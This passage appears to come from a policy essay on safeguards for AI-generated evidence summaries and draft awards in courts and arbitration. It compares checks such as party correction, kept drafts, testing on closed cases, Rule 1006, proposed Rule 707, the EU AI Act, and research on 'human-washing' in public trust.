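If the software dropped "or I was going to tell him", the shop's lawyer could point this out in comments that the arbitrator sees before deciding the case, so the arbitrator would still learn of the doubt. Few other safeguards deal with omissions and slanted selection as well as this one, because it lets someone who knows what is missing read the text.

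But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A summary might correctly give both 2:15 and 2:35, and the draft award might then adopt 2:15 without giving a reason. Neither side could object until the award was final, and the arbitrator could then correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify, so they can't ask how closely he or she read the draft.

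Arbitrators also have little time to check the output, because the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, unless the American Arbitration Association (AAA) extends it in unusual circumstances. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* asks how arbitrators can check the output properly and still save time. The AAA reports that cases cost 35% to 45% less and finish 20% to 25% sooner, but neither figure measures accuracy. The service is limited to cases that arbitrators can decide from documents. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the tool is "not yet" suitable for complex or subjective cases, so a dispute over whether the shop assistant is telling the truth would be a poor fit.

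A court could borrow this method and extend it to draft findings, much as the trial judge in *Anderson* let the city object to its opponent's draft. It could limit each side to a fixed number of corrections, each with a line reference, to stop the parties from rearguing the whole case. The method depends on two capable parties. An AAA case goes ahead even if one side files nothing, which leaves only the other side to correct the summary.

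### Disclosure, kept drafts, tests and appeals

Parties can correct a summary only if they know it exists. A notice that the court "used AI" isn't enough, because they need the summary itself to see which testimony it left out. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) similarly base the right to an explanation of a court's AI on the value of being able to contest it.

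Judges can fairly object that their notes and their clerks' memos are private, and that a duty to share every draft might lead them to hide their use of AI. A reasonable compromise is to require judges to share a model-written account of evidence only if they rely on it without having read the evidence. A judge who uses a model to tidy their own prose would have nothing to disclose. The same rule should apply to a clerk's memo, although courts have never required that.

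Saved prompts and drafts would show whether a judge had asked for facts "showing how" a law limited speech, or had signed a draft without changing a word. A court could seal these records and let an appeals judge open them if a party gave a good reason.

Tests on closed cases can reveal a product's recurring errors, such as missing corrections on a separate sheet. But it takes many cases to show that serious errors are rare. A tool that makes a serious error in 5% of cases still has about a 5% chance of making none in 60 test cases. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence would take about 300 cases without a serious error, and the vendor's next update might change the rate. Courts could also test the reviewers by planting mistakes in drafts for closed cases and counting how many the judges find.

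An appeal comes last and catches the least, because the losing party must first notice the mistake.

| Safeguard | Wrong or invented claim | Lost doubt | Omission | Slanted selection or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot check | Fair | Poor | None | None |
| Full check of pinpoint citations | Good | Fair | None | Poor |
| Reading the record first | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| List of gaps and conflicts | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
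| Notice that the court used AI | None | None | None | None |
| Correction by both parties | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Kept prompts and drafts | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Tests on closed cases | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Appeal | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |

These ratings are rough because nobody has directly compared the safeguards in a court. The rating for correction depends on both parties having good lawyers and enough time. Tests on closed cases can keep a bad product out of court, but they can't find an error in the current case.

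### What the law already requires

The US Federal Rule of Evidence 1006, which predates language models, lets a party use a summary to prove what is in documents, recordings or photographs that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party must make the originals or copies available to the other parties. The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the summary. If the customer's lawyers had a model summarise five years of cleaning logs, the shop's lawyers could compare the summary with the logs and object.

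Rule 1006 relies on an opponent having access to the originals, which is a good principle for any summary. But the rule covers only what a party offers as evidence, so it doesn't apply when a judge privately asks a model to condense the same logs.

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's view that no American rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Proposed Rule 707 would cover some AI output that reaches a court without an expert to explain it. Under the latest official text, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party offering it would have to prove that it was reliable. This would normally take an expert, and the other side would have to get notice.

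The proposal has been losing momentum. Its drafters revised it in May 2026 after mixed public comments and chose to study it further. The committee above them sent it back in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* then reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their project on AI rules. Ontario, by contrast, is moving ahead with its own rules. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that a committee there expected to have a draft in November.

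Rule 707 would probably do little about factual narratives even if it took effect. Summarising testimony doesn't usually take an expert, so a model's summary would often fall outside the rule, and so would a judge's own working draft. The drafters' note is more useful, because it lists questions that any court should ask before it buys a summarising tool, including whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances like the court's, what records it keeps and what it deletes, and whether people independent of the developer can get access to evaluate it.

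Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The Act treats similar tools in arbitration the same way. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, build in logging, report accuracy and design for human oversight. The Act names automation bias as something the people overseeing these systems should be aware of.

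These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have moved the date to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the new date in Article 113 of the Act. Even then, some summarising tools may be exempt, because the Act excludes certain systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that a person will make. A vendor could say that a witness summary merely prepares for the judge's assessment, while critics who think summarising is part of judging would say that the summary is itself an assessment.

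### Why public trust is a poor test of oversight

Courts also want the public to accept their procedures, and a human reviewer seems to win that acceptance very easily. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB of a talk on the research, each participant read about a court with only a human judge, only an algorithm, or a judge who used an algorithm's advice. Where there was a judge, the review was either thorough or brief.

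People thought the algorithm alone was less fair than a human judge. When a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, participants on average thought the procedure was as fair as human judging, even if the review was minimal. Human review closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

Public acceptance can't show that oversight is real. Suppose 70% of people call a ruling fair whether the review was thorough or just a quick glance. A court that surveys them will get the same answer whether its judges read the drafts or just sign them. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate.

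The participants judged descriptions of procedures and had no case of their own at stake. A party who knew that the judge had spent four minutes on the file might be less forgiving, but most parties won't know. The same caution applies to the American Arbitration Association's point, in *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, that parties accept outcomes more readily when they feel heard. That is a real benefit, and a fluent restatement of a party's argument may well provide it, but a party can feel heard and still lose because of a wrong date. Testing whether judges and arbitrators catch errors planted in drafts, and comparing drafts with signed rulings, would give better evidence of oversight than any survey of trust.

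### Matching the checks to the stakes

A timeline of filing dates and hearings used to schedule a case needs very little oversight. A clerk can compare it with the court's own list, and the lawyers will soon complain about a wrong date. A witness summary that the judge uses only to find the right page needs pinpoint citations and should come from a product that has done well on closed cases. If the judge starts copying sentences from it, the court should treat that as a different use.

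Uncontested debt claims need more checking than their size suggests, because nobody on the other side will correct a mistake. Someone at the court should check the quotation supporting each legal requirement, and the court should regularly audit a sample of approved claims against the full files. Asylum interviews also need more checking, although the claimant is there and can correct mistakes. An official who plans to rely on a summary should first give it to the claimant, with the transcript, in a language the claimant can read.

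In a civil trial like the supermarket case, the judge should read all the testimony on the disputed facts before opening a model's account of them. Both sides should receive that account, with its list of conflicts, and have a few days to correct it. The court should keep the prompt and the draft. For background that nobody disputes, such as the layout of the shop, it is enough that neither party objects.

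No amount of checking makes it safe for a model's narrative to replace the evidence on a disputed fact in a criminal trial. The factfinder has to hear the evidence anyway, so the model could save only writing time, and a mistake could send someone to prison. Jurors should not receive a model's account of disputed testimony, though they could reasonably ask to see a passage that software has found. If a judge sitting alone has to decide whether a man carried a knife all evening or went home to fetch it, the judge should write that finding unaided and only then use a model to look for testimony that contradicts it.
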